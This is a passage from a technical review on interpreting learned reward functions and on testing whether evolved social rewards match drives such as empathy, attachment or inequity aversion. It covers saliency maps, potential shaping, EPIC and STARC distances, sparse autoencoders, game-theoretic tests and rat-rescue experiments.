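The learned reward's guidance is even clearer in another version of the task, where lives last 1,000 episodes and A and C, worth 1 and −1, swap values every 250 episodes. A few episodes before a swap, the reward became negative for the agent's current behaviour, even though that behaviour was still the best available. The policy became less settled, and the agent adapted quickly once the swap came. If a neighbour's helpfulness changed on a similar schedule, the same rewards would look like a growing dislike of a friend.

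The reward network also worked for agents unlike those it was trained with. Zheng and colleagues reversed the meanings of left and right and of up and down, then separately added four diagonal moves, and new agents still learned from the same rewards. Agents with a different learning algorithm, Q-learning, did too. The rewards transferred to the new moves because they depend on changes in the agent's situation, not on particular actions. Policies transferred by two other methods did poorly when the moves were reversed.

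This is good evidence that the network encodes what should happen rather than how to make it happen. But it doesn't show whether the network encodes goals or advice, because a Q-learning agent in Random ABC also needs to try both A and C.

### Saliency maps and hand-made inputs

A saliency map shows which inputs affect the reward most at a given moment. To make one, the researcher computes the gradient of the reward, which is how much the reward would change if each input changed slightly. An occlusion map serves a similar purpose for images. The researcher blurs one patch at a time and records how the reward changes. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) applied both methods to networks they had trained to predict the known rewards of simple games.

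In one game, a goal block appears in either of two corners, and the agent earns 1 for reaching it. The network received one image from before each move and one from after. To copy the true rule, it would have to find the goal in the first image and check whether the agent covers it in the second. The saliency map showed that the first image had little effect on the network's output. Michaud and colleagues guessed that the network returned 1 whenever the second image contained no visible goal, since an agent standing on the goal hides it.

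They tested the guess with handmade images. When they deleted the goal, the network returned nearly 1, although the agent had not reached a goal. When they put goals in both corners and the agent reached one, it returned nearly 0. With many goals, the reward was negative. The network was penalising visible goals, which in the original game has the same effect as rewarding the agent for reaching the goal.

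A social reward could have the same fault. If hungry neighbours stay in view and fed ones wander off, a reward for "the neighbour is fed" and a reward for "no hungry neighbour in view" will agree throughout the search. Deleting the neighbour from the input distinguishes them, because only the second condition is then met. An agent with the second reward could also satisfy it by driving the neighbour away.

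Saliency maps are a good source of guesses but weak evidence by themselves. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers used these maps to explain game-playing agents and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. Maps can also highlight inputs that hardly matter for learning. In the Atari game Seaquest, the map of Michaud and colleagues' reward network highlighted the score display. Yet agents trained on the learned reward scored 41% as much as agents trained on the true reward when the display was present, and 58% as much when it was removed.

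Many maps, including the ones for the goal game, also show only the size of the gradient and not its sign, so readers cannot use them to distinguish compassion from spite.

Hand-made inputs give firmer evidence about the reward, but not about its effect on behavior. Michaud and colleagues trained agents on a faulty reward network in a world with two goals. The network returned badly wrong values there, yet the agents did almost as well as those trained on the true reward. The network would fail only in a more unusual world, such as one with an object that removes every goal. An artificial input can also be so far from a network's training data that the output may be unrelated to the motive that the search selected. This is more likely for a network with memory, because the input history has to be plausible as well as the current image.

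### Comparing trajectories

One way to keep inputs plausible is to generate them in the environment. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) take a path an agent actually followed and have the agent act differently from one point onward. They compare the average reward on the two paths. Zheng and colleagues' paths to A, B and C work in much the same way, but Wehner and colleagues choose the comparisons automatically.

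Their search scores each pair of paths on six criteria. The rewards should differ clearly, the paths should otherwise be similar, and each pair should add something to the pairs already shown. The paths should also separate where the choice matters, the alternative should be one a trained agent could plausibly take, and both paths should be short.

They tried this on a game in which a player rescues people from a burning building, with a reward function learned from demonstrations. To measure how informative the comparisons were, they trained a second neural network on 800 of them to predict the rewards of new paths. Its predictions correlated at most 0.60 with the true outputs, so it had learned some of the reward function but missed a good deal.

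The study covered one reward function in one environment and involved no human readers. The method also needs an environment that can return to an earlier state. In a social world, the neighbour will react to whatever the agent does differently, so two paths may differ in the neighbour's hunger, position and behaviour at once. This makes it hard to tell which difference changed the reward.

### Simplifying the reward

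Sometimes a reward function looks complicated only because of how it spreads reward over time. Jenner and Gleave (2022), in *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability*, look for a simpler function that ranks policies the same way. They use potential shaping, which adds and removes reward along the way without changing that ranking. They search by computer for the shaping that leaves as many rewards as possible near zero, or that makes the reward vary as smoothly as possible from step to step.

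In a 10-by-10 grid world that rewards only one goal square, researchers disguised the reward by adding bonuses for approaching the goal or, in another version, random shaping. The search recovered a reward close to the original. With a social reward, the same search might replace small bonuses for every step towards a hungry neighbour with a single reward when the neighbour eats. The agent would then appear to value the neighbour's meal rather than the neighbour's company.

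The method worked less well on rewards learned from data. Those learned from preferences in the grid world stayed noisy, and those learned from demonstrations differed even more from the true reward. Jenner and Gleave think the remaining noise in a second task, where a car has to climb a hill, probably reflects real errors in the learned reward.

They also warn that shaping can make a policy easier or harder to learn. This matters a great deal for a reward found by search. The search may have selected the small bonuses because untrained agents never reached the neighbour without them. A researcher can use the simplified reward to identify the goal, but should keep the original to explain why the search selected it.

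### Trees and short formulas

Another approach is to replace the network with a readable model. Russell and Santos (2019), whose work Jenner and Gleave describe, fitted a simpler model to an existing reward function. The simpler model is usually not equivalent to the original, and the difference may be what the researcher needs to know about.

Kalra and Brown (2023), in *Can Differentiable Decision Trees Enable Interpretable Reward Learning from Human Feedback?*, avoided the copying step by learning the reward as a small decision tree from the start. In one task, a cart has to keep a pole upright without running off its track. The tree for this task had three decision points, and nearly all of them depended on the pole's angle, so the researchers could see before training any agent that the reward ignored the edge of the track. Agents trained on it scored 191 to 200 out of 200 from ordinary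 starting positions, but only about 8 when they started near the edge. An ordinary reward network had the same fault, but it showed up only after agents were trained.

Larger trees were hard to interpret, and on Atari games the best results came from averaging over every branch, which makes the reward unreadable again. Kalra and Brown left the conversion of existing reward networks into trees to future work.

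Short formulas can also fail to correspond to any named motive. In *Learning Intrinsic Symbolic Rewards in Reinforcement Learning*, Sheikh, Khadka and colleagues (2020) evolved reward functions as mathematical expressions. One of them, for a helicopter game, had 22 operations, while the curiosity module they compared it with had 5,634 parameters. But the expression includes the tangent of the cosine of the distance to the next obstacle, and they do not claim that it is interpretable.

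*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (2026) introduces a method that infers readable conditions for when a history-dependent reward changes. For a reward like the one in Random ABC, a useful condition would be "the agent has tried A but not C".

### Sparse autoencoders

Large language models are often trained with a reward model, a network that scores their answers. Researchers have recently examined these reward models with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to reconstruct the first network's internal activity from a large dictionary of features, only a few of which can be active at once. Researchers hope each feature will correspond to one recognisable idea, even if the original network spread that idea over many units.

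Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, trained one on the activity of a reward model that had learned to judge safe and unsafe answers. Its dictionary had 16,384 features, with 64 active at a time. They scored each feature by

$$s=\frac{h^+-h^-}{h^++h^-+C}$$

where *h*⁺ is the feature's total activity on preferred answers, *h*⁻ is its total on rejected ones, and *C* is an average that stops rarely active features from getting extreme scores. They then had a language model label the highest-scoring features. The top one, with a score of 0.59, received a label about harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. A positive score means that the feature was more active on *preferred* answers, so the label gives the topic without showing whether the reward model likes or dislikes it. A feature labelled "neighbour in distress" would leave the same question open.

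*Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by building the autoencoder into the reward model. The reward is then a weighted sum of the features, and each weight shows the direction and strength of a feature's effect. For example, a feature for calculations and programming had a small positive weight. The reward model has to be trained in this form, so the method can't be applied to a finished one.

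A feature that separates high rewards from low ones may represent something simpler than its name suggests. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) collected 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward solutions to reasoning problems. They trained an autoencoder on the activity of a language model, not a reward model, as it processed these solutions. A selected set of features separated the two groups cleanly, which could easily be mistaken for a discovery about good reasoning.

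High-reward solutions differed from the others mostly in being complete. 99% of them contained a boxed final answer, compared with 69% of the others. A classifier given only a solution's length, whether its reasoning section was closed and whether it had a boxed answer ranked a random high-reward solution above a random low-reward one about 70% of the time. Simple cues may also predict the reward in a social world, where hungry neighbours may move more slowly or stay closer to the agent. A researcher should check how well such cues predict the reward before calling a feature "concern".

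*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) also raises doubts about the method itself. It tested four types of autoencoder on artificial activity generated from known features with realistically uneven frequencies. Three of the four found only 7% to 9% of the features, although they accounted for 71% of the variation in activity. On real language models, autoencoders with parts fixed at random values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the idea it names.

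### What has been tried on social rewards

None of these studies probed a social reward found by search. The table shows how close each method has come.

| Method | Tested on | Found by search? | Social content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward along chosen paths | Single-agent grid worlds | Yes | None |
| Saliency, occlusion and hand-made inputs | Grid worlds and Atari games | No | None |
| Counterfactual trajectories | A rescue game | No | People to rescue, but no study of social motives |
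| Simplification by shaping | Grid worlds and a car on a hill | No | None |
| Small decision trees | Pole balancing, grid worlds and Atari games | No | None |
| Short formulas | Control tasks, video games and football | Yes | Teammates and opponents, but no study of social motives |
| Sparse autoencoders | Language models and their reward models | No | Text about safety and ethics |

For evolved social rewards, the main precedent is still reading the 14-number networks directly. Of the methods in the table, testing with hand-made inputs is the best place to start, because it needs only a working copy of the reward network and lets researchers vary one fact about a neighbour at a time.

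### A protocol for a social reward

The test starts with recorded lives from the environment that the search used. The tester picks moments early and late in each life, saves the contents of the network's memory at each one, and starts every variant from that saved state. The agent's own food, position, action and task reward stay the same across variants. If the network limits its output, the tester also records the reward before that step. Zheng and colleagues' network keeps every reward between about −1.57 and 1.57, and a strong effect can look weak near those limits.

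1. **Vary only the neighbour's state.** Keep the neighbour in view on the same square and change its energy from starving to full. Repeat this with the agent hungry and with the agent well fed. If the reward always rises with the neighbour's energy, the result fits affective empathy. If the direction changes when the neighbour has as much as the agent, it fits inequity aversion.

2. **Vary only the neighbour's visibility.** Let the network observe the neighbour for several steps, in one version hungry and in the other fed, then hide it behind a wall. Suppose the reward is 0.2 with a hungry neighbour in view and 0.7 with a fed one, a gap of 0.5. If the two rewards are 0.65 and 0.7 once the neighbour is hidden, nine-tenths of the gap has gone, as the distress formula predicts. Under the concern formula, the gap would stay near 0.5. Hiding an ordinary object in the same way shows how much of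 the change comes from the wall itself.

3. **Vary only the neighbour's identity.** Take a life in which the agent grew up beside neighbour X and rarely met neighbour Y, and put each of them in turn on the same square with the same energy. Then replay the whole life with the two identities exchanged and repeat the comparison. If the reward is 0.3 higher for X in the first life and 0.3 higher for Y in the second, it follows the agent's experience, as attachment requires. If it is 0.3 higher for X both times, the network has a fixed preference for something about X.

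Recording both the immediate reward at each step and the reward over the next 20 or so steps can catch delayed responses from a network with memory. Running the same tests on untrained networks of the same design shows how large a gap can arise by chance. Comparing early and late moments helps separate a lasting motive from rewards that guide exploration. If the world changes on a schedule, some of these moments should come just before a change.

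## Measuring the distance between a learned reward and a drive formula

Probing a reward network produces a list of situations with a reward for each, and a drive formula assigns its own rewards to the same situations. Comparing the two by subtracting one set of rewards from the other can be badly misleading. Doubling every reward changes the numbers without changing what the agent prefers. Conversely, Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that two reward functions can be almost identical numerically and still rank policies in opposite orders. For example, an agent that gains 0.001 when a neighbour eats is kind and one that loses 0.001 is spiteful, even though their rewards differ by only 0.002.

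Reward can also shift from one moment to another without changing which policies score highest. This is harder to notice, and it can make one drive look like another.

### One motive that looks like two

Suppose an agent is in one of two states, Apart from a neighbour or Together with it. At each step it can stay or switch, and its discount factor is 0.9. Reward A is 1 for every step that ends in Together.

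Now give each state *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential. Potential shaping adds the discounted potential of the state the agent enters and subtracts the potential of the state it leaves:

$$R'(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

With a potential of 5 for Together and 0 for Apart, shaping turns reward A into reward B:

| Move | Reward A | Shaping | Reward B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart to Together | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 0 = 4.5 | 5.5 |
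| Together to Together | 1 | 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Together to Apart | 0 | 0 − 5 = −5 | −5 |
| Apart to Apart | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rewards A and B rank every policy alike, but they look like different social drives. A looks like a taste for company, while B looks like attachment, with a large reward for reunion, a large penalty for separation and little in between.

For example, an agent that starts Apart, joins its neighbour and stays collects a total of 10 under both rewards. Under A, it collects 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Under B, it collects 5.5 for the reunion and then 0.5 × (0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 4.5. The agent can't exploit B by repeatedly leaving and rejoining, because each separation subtracts 5 from its reward. If it switches at every step, it collects about 5.26 under both rewards.

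The totals agree because the potentials cancel. Each state's potential is added on arrival and subtracted on departure, so over *T* steps shaping adds only γ^*T* Φ(*s_T*) − Φ(*s*₀). The first term approaches zero over a long life, and the second depends only on where the agent started. Whatever it does, an agent that starts Together therefore gets 5 less under B than under A.

### When two reward functions rank all policies alike

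Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two reward functions rank all policies the same way exactly when one can be turned into the other by some combination of potential shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and redistribution over next states.

Redistribution moves reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the average. Suppose a neighbour accepts half the apples an agent offers. A reward of 1 for an accepted offer and 0 for a refused one has the same average as a reward of 0.5 for any offer. The first looks like pleasure in the neighbour's gain and the second like pleasure in giving, but they favour the same policies. Redistribution also allows any change to the rewards for events that never happen. If neighbours can't die in the simulation, the reward for a neighbour's death can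 take any value, and a researcher who shows the network an image of a dead neighbour would measure a reward that never affected any agent.

The equivalence holds only for a particular discount and particular transition probabilities. If Together had a potential of 20 instead of 5, reward B would give 19 for reunion, −1 for staying together and −20 for separation. At a discount of 0.9, the total discounted reward for joining the neighbour and staying would still be 19 − 9 = 10. At 0.99 it would be 19 − 99 = −80, and the agent would do better to stay away. The researcher therefore has to use the discount the agents learned with when removing shaping.

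Short episodes need care because discounting has little time to shrink the final potential. In a three-step episode that starts Apart, spending two steps Together and then leaving earns 1.9 under A, while staying away until the last step earns 0.81. Under B the first path still earns 1.9, but the second earns about 4.5, so the ranking reverses. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) describes the standard remedy, which is to give every terminal state a potential of zero.

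Sharing the same *best* policy is a weaker relation, because two reward functions can do so and still rank the other outcomes differently. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this danger with three states. In a social version of the example, one agent might rank its caregiver first, a stranger second and solitude last, while another also ranks the caregiver first but prefers solitude to the stranger. Both stay with the caregiver, and their behaviour differs only once the caregiver is gone.

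### EPIC

Gleave and colleagues turned the equivalence into a measure of distance called EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison). It works in two steps. The first removes any shaping by converting each reward function to a canonical form:

$$C(s,a,s')=R(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\mu(s')-\mu(s)-\gamma\,\bar\mu$$

Here μ(*s*) is the average reward for moves out of state *s*, and μ̄ is the average over all moves. Both averages use states and actions sampled from distributions the researcher chooses. Shaping changes these averages by just enough to cancel its effect on the original reward.

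For reward B, with all states equally likely, moves out of Apart average 2.75, moves out of Together average −2.25, and all four moves average 0.25. The canonical reward for reunion is therefore

$$5.5+0.9\times(-2.25)-2.75-0.9\times0.25=0.5$$

Staying together also comes to 0.5, and the two moves that end in Apart come to −0.5. Reward A gives the same four numbers.

The second step computes the Pearson correlation ρ between the two canonical rewards over a sample of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for equivalent rewards, about 0.71 for uncorrelated ones and 1 for exact opposites. The raw numbers for A and B have a correlation of 0.74, which gives a distance of 0.36, but the EPIC distance between A and B is 0.

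Attachment and a taste for company are different drives, but a world with only the states Apart and Together can't distinguish them, because attachment requires the agent to prefer a particular individual. If we split Together into With Caregiver and With Stranger, a taste for company gives a reward of 1 in both states, while attachment gives 1 only with the caregiver. With all transitions equally likely, the EPIC distance between the two rewards is 0.5, and shaping can't remove it.

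Gleave and colleagues also proved that a small distance limits regret, the reward an agent loses by following the policy that is optimal for the other reward function, but the limit is very loose. In the two-state world with two actions and uniform sampling, a distance of 0.1 limits regret only to 128 times the typical size of a reward. No policy there can collect more than 10 times the largest reward, so the limit rules out no possible regret.

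### What STARC adds

EPIC removes differences due to shaping and scaling but not redistribution, so it can give a nonzero distance between reward functions that rank all policies alike. It also counts rewards for impossible transitions. STARC (Standardised Reward Comparison), a family of measures that Skalse and colleagues developed, removes differences due to shaping, scaling and redistribution. The researcher converts each reward function to a canonical form that accounts for how the environment behaves, divides it by its overall size, and then measures the distance between the results.

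One way to do the first step is to choose any fixed policy π, such as moving at random, and estimate the value *V*^π of each state under it. The canonical reward is then the average of *R* − *V*^π(*s*) + γ*V*^π(*s′*) over the next states that could follow. In the two-state world, random movement is worth 5 from either state under A, while under B it is worth 5 from Apart and 0 from Together. For both rewards, substituting these values again gives 0.5 for moves that end in Together and −0.5 for the others.

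A STARC distance of zero means that two reward functions rank all policies the same way, and Skalse and colleagues proved that the distance gives upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret. They also tested how well different measures tracked regret across 49,152 pairs of reward functions in small random environments. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.856 for the STARC measure that used the same kind of distance as EPIC, and 0.782 for DARD, an earlier measure by Wulfe and colleagues (2022) that gives more weight to transitions the environment allows. Seemingly minor changes to how EPIC scaled rewards and measured the gap between them reduced its correlation to 0.052.

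In practice, the distances themselves are hard to interpret. Skalse and colleagues used sampling to estimate STARC distances in a simulated task in which a robot arm reaches for a target. They compared the true reward with four others:

| Compared with the true reward | Estimated distance |
|---|---|
| The same reward with random shaping | 0.90 |
| A reward with a second, less important target | 1.26 |
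| A random reward | 1.38 |
| The true reward with its sign reversed | 1.71 |

The order is right, but the first distance should have been 0. Skalse and colleagues think it came out higher because the estimate adds up absolute differences, so noise can only increase it. A researcher who got 0.90 for a learned reward and a drive formula couldn't tell whether the two were equivalent without also scoring a pair known to be equivalent.

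### When the sample misses transitions

*Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos, 2025) addresses another practical problem with EPIC, which averages over every pair of states, including pairs the agent can never move between. A 10-by-10 grid has 10,000 pairs of states, but an agent that moves one square at a time can make fewer than 400 different transitions. If a researcher has only recorded rewards to work with, the usual estimate divides their sum by the number of rewards a full set would contain, which in effect counts the missing ones as zero.

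Nyanhongo and colleagues demonstrated the effect with a reward that was constant apart from random shaping, so its canonical form should not have varied. It did not vary when the sample included every transition, but the standard deviation of the canonical reward was 2.84 when a third of the transitions were missing and 7.36 when 77% were missing.

Social drives are especially vulnerable to this problem because an agent with a strong attachment rarely leaves its companion. If the recorded life in the two-state world contains no separations, counting the missing reward as zero raises the estimated EPIC distance between A and B from 0 to 0.40, even though they are equivalent.

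Nyanhongo and colleagues' measure, SRRD (Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance), averages mainly over moves that follow one another in the sample. This alone would leave some shaping behind, because different states lead to different places. They added four terms from one step further ahead to cancel it. SRRD gave more stable results than EPIC in their demonstration. In another experiment, they inferred reward functions from the behaviour of different agents, and SRRD was better at grouping those that came from the same agent. Its theoretical advantage assumes that the sample contains nearly all the ordinary onward moves, so it cannot make up for a sample with no separations. A researcher with a working copy of the reward network can feed it the missing transitions.

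Even with perfect estimates, the distance depends on how often each situation occurs in the sample. In the three-state example, attachment and a taste for company were 0.5 apart when the agent was equally likely to be alone, with the caregiver or with the stranger. If only 5% of the sampled moves end with the stranger, and the rest divide equally between the other two states, the distance falls to 0.22. At 1% it falls to 0.10. The motives are the same in each case, but the sample contains fewer moves that end with the stranger, the only situation that distinguishes attachment from a taste for company.

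### Scoring a learned reward

The agent's own food can hide a social motive in the same way. Suppose one reward function is *r_i* + 0.1*r_j* and another is *r_i* − 0.1*r_j*, where *r_i* is the agent's own reward and *r_j* is its neighbour's. If the two rewards vary independently and by the same amount, the functions have a correlation of 0.98 and a distance of only 0.10, although the first is mildly altruistic and the second mildly spiteful. The remedy is to put the agent's own reward in canonical form too, use regression to remove its contribution from both functions, and compare what is left, which raises the distance in this example to 1.

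A fair comparison could go as follows:

1. **Write down the candidates.** Include several drive formulas, their opposites, and a formula with only the agent's own reward. Use published human coefficients where they exist. If you also fit coefficients to the learned reward, fit them on one set of transitions and score them on another.
2. **Choose the transitions before seeing any scores.** Combine ordinary recorded lives with enough rare but possible situations to separate the candidates, such as separations, meetings with strangers and moments when the neighbour has more food.
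3. **Compute the distances.** Convert every function to canonical form in the same way, with the agents' own discount. Score the whole reward first, then score it again with the agent's own reward removed.
4. **Calibrate the scale.** Add random shaping to each drive formula and measure its distance from the original. That score is what equivalence looks like with this method and sample.
5. **Score random reward functions.** Draw perhaps 1,000 sets of weights for the same network design and measure their distances from every formula. A distance of 0.20 from attachment is unimpressive if 300 of the random networks come at least as close.
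6. **Allow for having tried several formulas.** The best of ten matches will look better than a single match, so compare it with each random network's own best match among the ten.
7. **Change the mix of transitions and repeat.** If the closest drive changes, report that instead of choosing one mix.

These measures assume that the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, so if a reward network has memory, the researcher has to count the memory's contents as part of the state. Another option is to compare whole lives. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) presents a measure of how closely a reward function's ranking of trajectories agrees with a person's. Shaping and rescaling the reward don't change this measure. A researcher could replace the person's ranking with a drive formula's. The result would still depend on sampling, because the researcher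 would have to choose which lives to rank.

### The shaping may be what the search selected

As the previous section noted, a search may have selected a reward function because its shaping helped untrained agents, yet all of this treats shaping as irrelevant. The equivalence result covers only how reward functions rank policies, not how quickly an agent learns from them.

Suppose agents learn the values of their actions, starting from zero. The first time an agent joins its neighbour, its estimate of that action's value moves towards 1 under A and towards 5.5 under B, which is much closer to the true value of 10. If lives are short, an agent rewarded by B may spend far more of its life Together. A search that favoured closeness could then strongly prefer B to A, although the EPIC distance between them is 0.

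Bahrpeyma describes a proof by Eric Wiewiora (2003) about learners that store a separate value for each action in each state. For these learners, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as initial values. An agent rewarded by B therefore behaves like an agent rewarded by A that starts with a value of 5 for being Together. This holds for the usual ways of choosing actions, but not necessarily for neural networks. Bahrpeyma also reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning by adding a constant to the potential, which should make no difference in theory.

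Whether to remove the shaping depends on the claim. Shaping is irrelevant to the claim that a learned reward favours the same policies as human attachment, but it is part of the evidence when the claim is that the agent's reward falls at separation and rises at reunion, as a child's feelings do. The safest course is to report the distance both before and after converting to canonical form.

Researchers can also test whether the shaping mattered to the search by training new agents for one ordinary lifetime each, some with the learned reward and some with its canonical form, and comparing their fitness. If the agents with the canonical form do just as well, the shaping was probably incidental. If they are less fit, the shaping was helping the agents learn. The same test would work with Jenner and Gleave's simplified rewards, described in the previous section.

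### Several learners

When several agents learn together, each agent's best policy depends on what the others do, so theorists ask whether shaping changes the Nash equilibria. Devlin and Kudenko (2011) proved that potential shaping does not change them, even if each agent has a different potential. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2014) proved this independently in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, and also proved the converse, that any other kind of extra reward will change the equilibria in some game.

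An ordinary empathy term does change the game. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) gives the example of a Prisoner's Dilemma in which each player receives the sum of both players' rewards. If cooperating lowers a player's own reward by 1 and raises the partner's by 5, it raises the sum by 4 whatever the partner does, so mutual cooperation replaces mutual defection as the only equilibrium of the one-round game.

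But some rewards that look like empathy are only shaping. If every state in which the neighbour is fed has a potential of 5, and the discount is again 0.9, the agent gains 4.5 when the neighbour becomes fed, loses 0.5 for each step the neighbour stays fed, and loses 5 when it becomes hungry again. A researcher who tested only the steps when the neighbour becomes fed or hungry would probably call this empathy, but the shaping term doesn't change any equilibrium. Its canonical form is zero everywhere, so it has no correlation with any drive formula.

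Such a term may still affect what the agents do. Garrido-Merchán points out that shaping can change *which* equilibrium learners reach, and many social games have more than one. In Dridi and Akçay's model, for example, chance events in the early rounds could decide whether a pair settled into cooperation or defection. A shaping term that brings agents together early in life could influence which of the two they settle into.

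Redistribution is less safe than shaping when neighbours learn. A reward of 1 for each accepted apple matched a reward of 0.5 for each offer only because the neighbour accepted half the offers. If the neighbour learns to accept 90%, the average rewards per offer become 0.9 and 0.5, and the two rewards may favour different policies. A STARC distance therefore applies only while the neighbours' behaviour stays fixed, and the researcher should recompute it at several stages of the neighbours' learning. Skalse and colleagues leave extending their theory to several agents as an open problem.

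## Designing tests that separate a social drive from its rivals

A learned reward function can closely match a drive formula across a sample of transitions and still have a rival explanation, because two motives may give the same rewards for every transition in the sample. To separate them, a researcher needs a situation in which they lead to different behaviour. The researcher can find one by writing every candidate as a formula, working out what an agent with each reward would do in each situation the simulator can produce, and dropping the situations in which all the agents would behave the same way, which often include the most obvious test.

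### A worked Prisoner's Dilemma

Suppose a search has produced agents that cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma where cooperating lowers a player's own payoff by 1 and raises the partner's by 3. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one cooperates, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. The candidate explanations for the agents' cooperation are Fehr–Schmidt inequity aversion and sympathy, which adds *w* times the partner's payoff to the agent's own.

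Cooperating with a partner who cooperates fits both inequity aversion and sympathy. An inequity-averse agent gets 2 from cooperating and 3 − 4β from defecting, because defecting puts it 4 ahead. It does better to cooperate if β is above 0.25, and the human average is about 0.33. A sympathetic agent gets 2 + 2*w* from cooperating and 3 − *w* from defecting, so it cooperates if *w* is above one third.

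The two agents can be distinguished only in the second situation, where the partner defects. Cooperating would then leave the inequity-averse agent 4 behind and give it −1 − 4α, while defecting gives it 0, so it defects. The sympathetic agent gets −1 + 3*w* from cooperating and 0 from defecting, so it still cooperates whenever *w* is above one third.

The table adds two more rivals and a third kind of partner. The inequity-averse agent has α = 0.5 and β = 0.4, the sympathetic agent has *w* = 0.5, and the last agent gets a bonus of 1.5 for cooperating, regardless of how cooperation affects the partner.

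| Reward function | Partner always cooperates | Partner always defects | Partner copies the agent's last move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Defects | Defects | Cooperates |
| Inequity aversion | Cooperates | Defects | Cooperates |
| Sympathy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| Bonus for cooperating | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

The copying partner is the most like a real companion, but it is no use as a test for a social drive. It returns each defection, so even a selfish agent learns to cooperate with it if the agent's discount factor is above one third.

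Testing with these partners doesn't separate sympathy from the bonus, but reducing the benefit does. If cooperating gives the partner only 1.5, helping a defector is worth −1 + 0.75 = −0.25 to the sympathetic agent, so it stops helping. The agent with the bonus still gets −1 + 1.5 = 0.5, so it keeps helping. Varying the benefit also measures how strong the sympathy is. An agent with *w* = 0.2 looks selfish when the benefit is 3, but starts to help a defector once the benefit exceeds 1/*w* = 5.

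The partners have to follow a script. The inequity-averse agent in the table gains from cooperating only when its partner cooperates more than 83% of the time. If two such agents learned together, starting with random choices, both would probably learn to defect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that neither disliked inequality.

### Rats that free a trapped companion

Animal researchers can't read an animal's reward function, so they have to address rival explanations through experimental design. For example, in *Helping a cagemate in need*, Ben-Ami Bartal, Decety and Mason (2011) put a rat in an arena with its cagemate locked in a plastic tube. The free rat could release its cagemate by tipping the door over. After 12 daily sessions, 23 of 30 free rats were opening the door regularly, usually within minutes.

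Three control groups tested simpler explanations. Only 2 of 20 rats came to open an empty tube regularly, so a liking for opening doors explained little of the behavior. Only 1 of 8 did so when the tube held a toy rat. The third group tested whether the mere presence of a companion made rats active enough to knock the door over. These rats had an empty tube and a free cagemate behind a perforated screen, and 2 of 12 became regular openers.

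Opening the door also gave the free rat company, which none of these controls addressed. Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues therefore changed the arena so that the trapped rat could leave only into a separate compartment. Nine rats kept opening the door for a cagemate over about four weeks, and they eventually stopped opening it when the tube was empty. But all nine had already spent 12 days in the original arena, where the two rats could meet once the door was open. When a rat failed to open the door in those sessions, the experimenter opened it halfway, so even slow learners found that an open door led to company.

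The rats' earlier training seems to matter. *No evidence tube entrapment distresses rodents in typical empathy tests* (Nugroho, Kusrohmaniah and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments by Silberberg and colleagues (2014) and by Silva and colleagues, in which rats with no earlier training did not keep opening a door that released a cagemate only into a more distant chamber. Silberberg and colleagues argue that the pursuit of social contact explains both sets of results. The results also fit a mixed explanation, in which social contact teaches rats to open the door and something else keeps them doing it.

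Nugroho and colleagues also question whether the trapped rat is distressed. They locked eight rats in the same model of tube for about 18 minutes in each of several sessions, then let them roam with the tube open. The rats spent about 20% of the final session inside it, although it took up only 6.6% of the floor. Rats that had never been locked in spent about 40% of the session there, but the difference was not statistically significant with groups this small. The difference was much larger in hamsters, which appeared in the tube in about 44 of 120 photographs if they had never been locked in, and in about 8 if they had. Nugroho and colleagues suggest that the hamsters had become bored with the tube, but mild distress would have the same effect. Their experiments make severe distress unlikely. However, Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues recorded alarm calls in 15% of sound samples with a trapped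 rat, against 3% to 5% in the controls.

Some rodents that free a companion may simply be interested in the apparatus. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice is Mediated by Their Interest in the Restraint* attributes mouse rescues to that interest. In *Are There Multiple Motivators for Helping Behavior in Rats?*, rats that had freed companions kept opening the box when it was empty. But in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate following shaping of the door opening*, Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019) taught rats to open the door before testing them. These rats opened it sooner and more often for a cagemate than for an empty tube, though less readily than for food.

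The most useful comparison keeps contact the same and changes only the other rat's distress. *The social life of Norway rats (Rattus norvegicus)*, a 2020 review, cites evidence that rats free partners only when the partners are stressed, which a simple wish for company does not predict. A simulated version could combine all these comparisons:

| Motive | Distressed partner, which then joins the agent | Distressed partner, which leaves by another exit | Comfortable partner, which then joins the agent | Empty tube |
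|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief of the partner's distress | Opens | Opens | Does not open | Does not open |
| Company | Opens | Does not open | Opens | Does not open |
| Interest in the door | Opens | Opens | Opens | Opens |

Each condition needs its own untrained agents, so that habits don't carry over from one to another. The researcher can also check that being trapped lowers the partner's own reward, which avoids the dispute over whether the tube is unpleasant.

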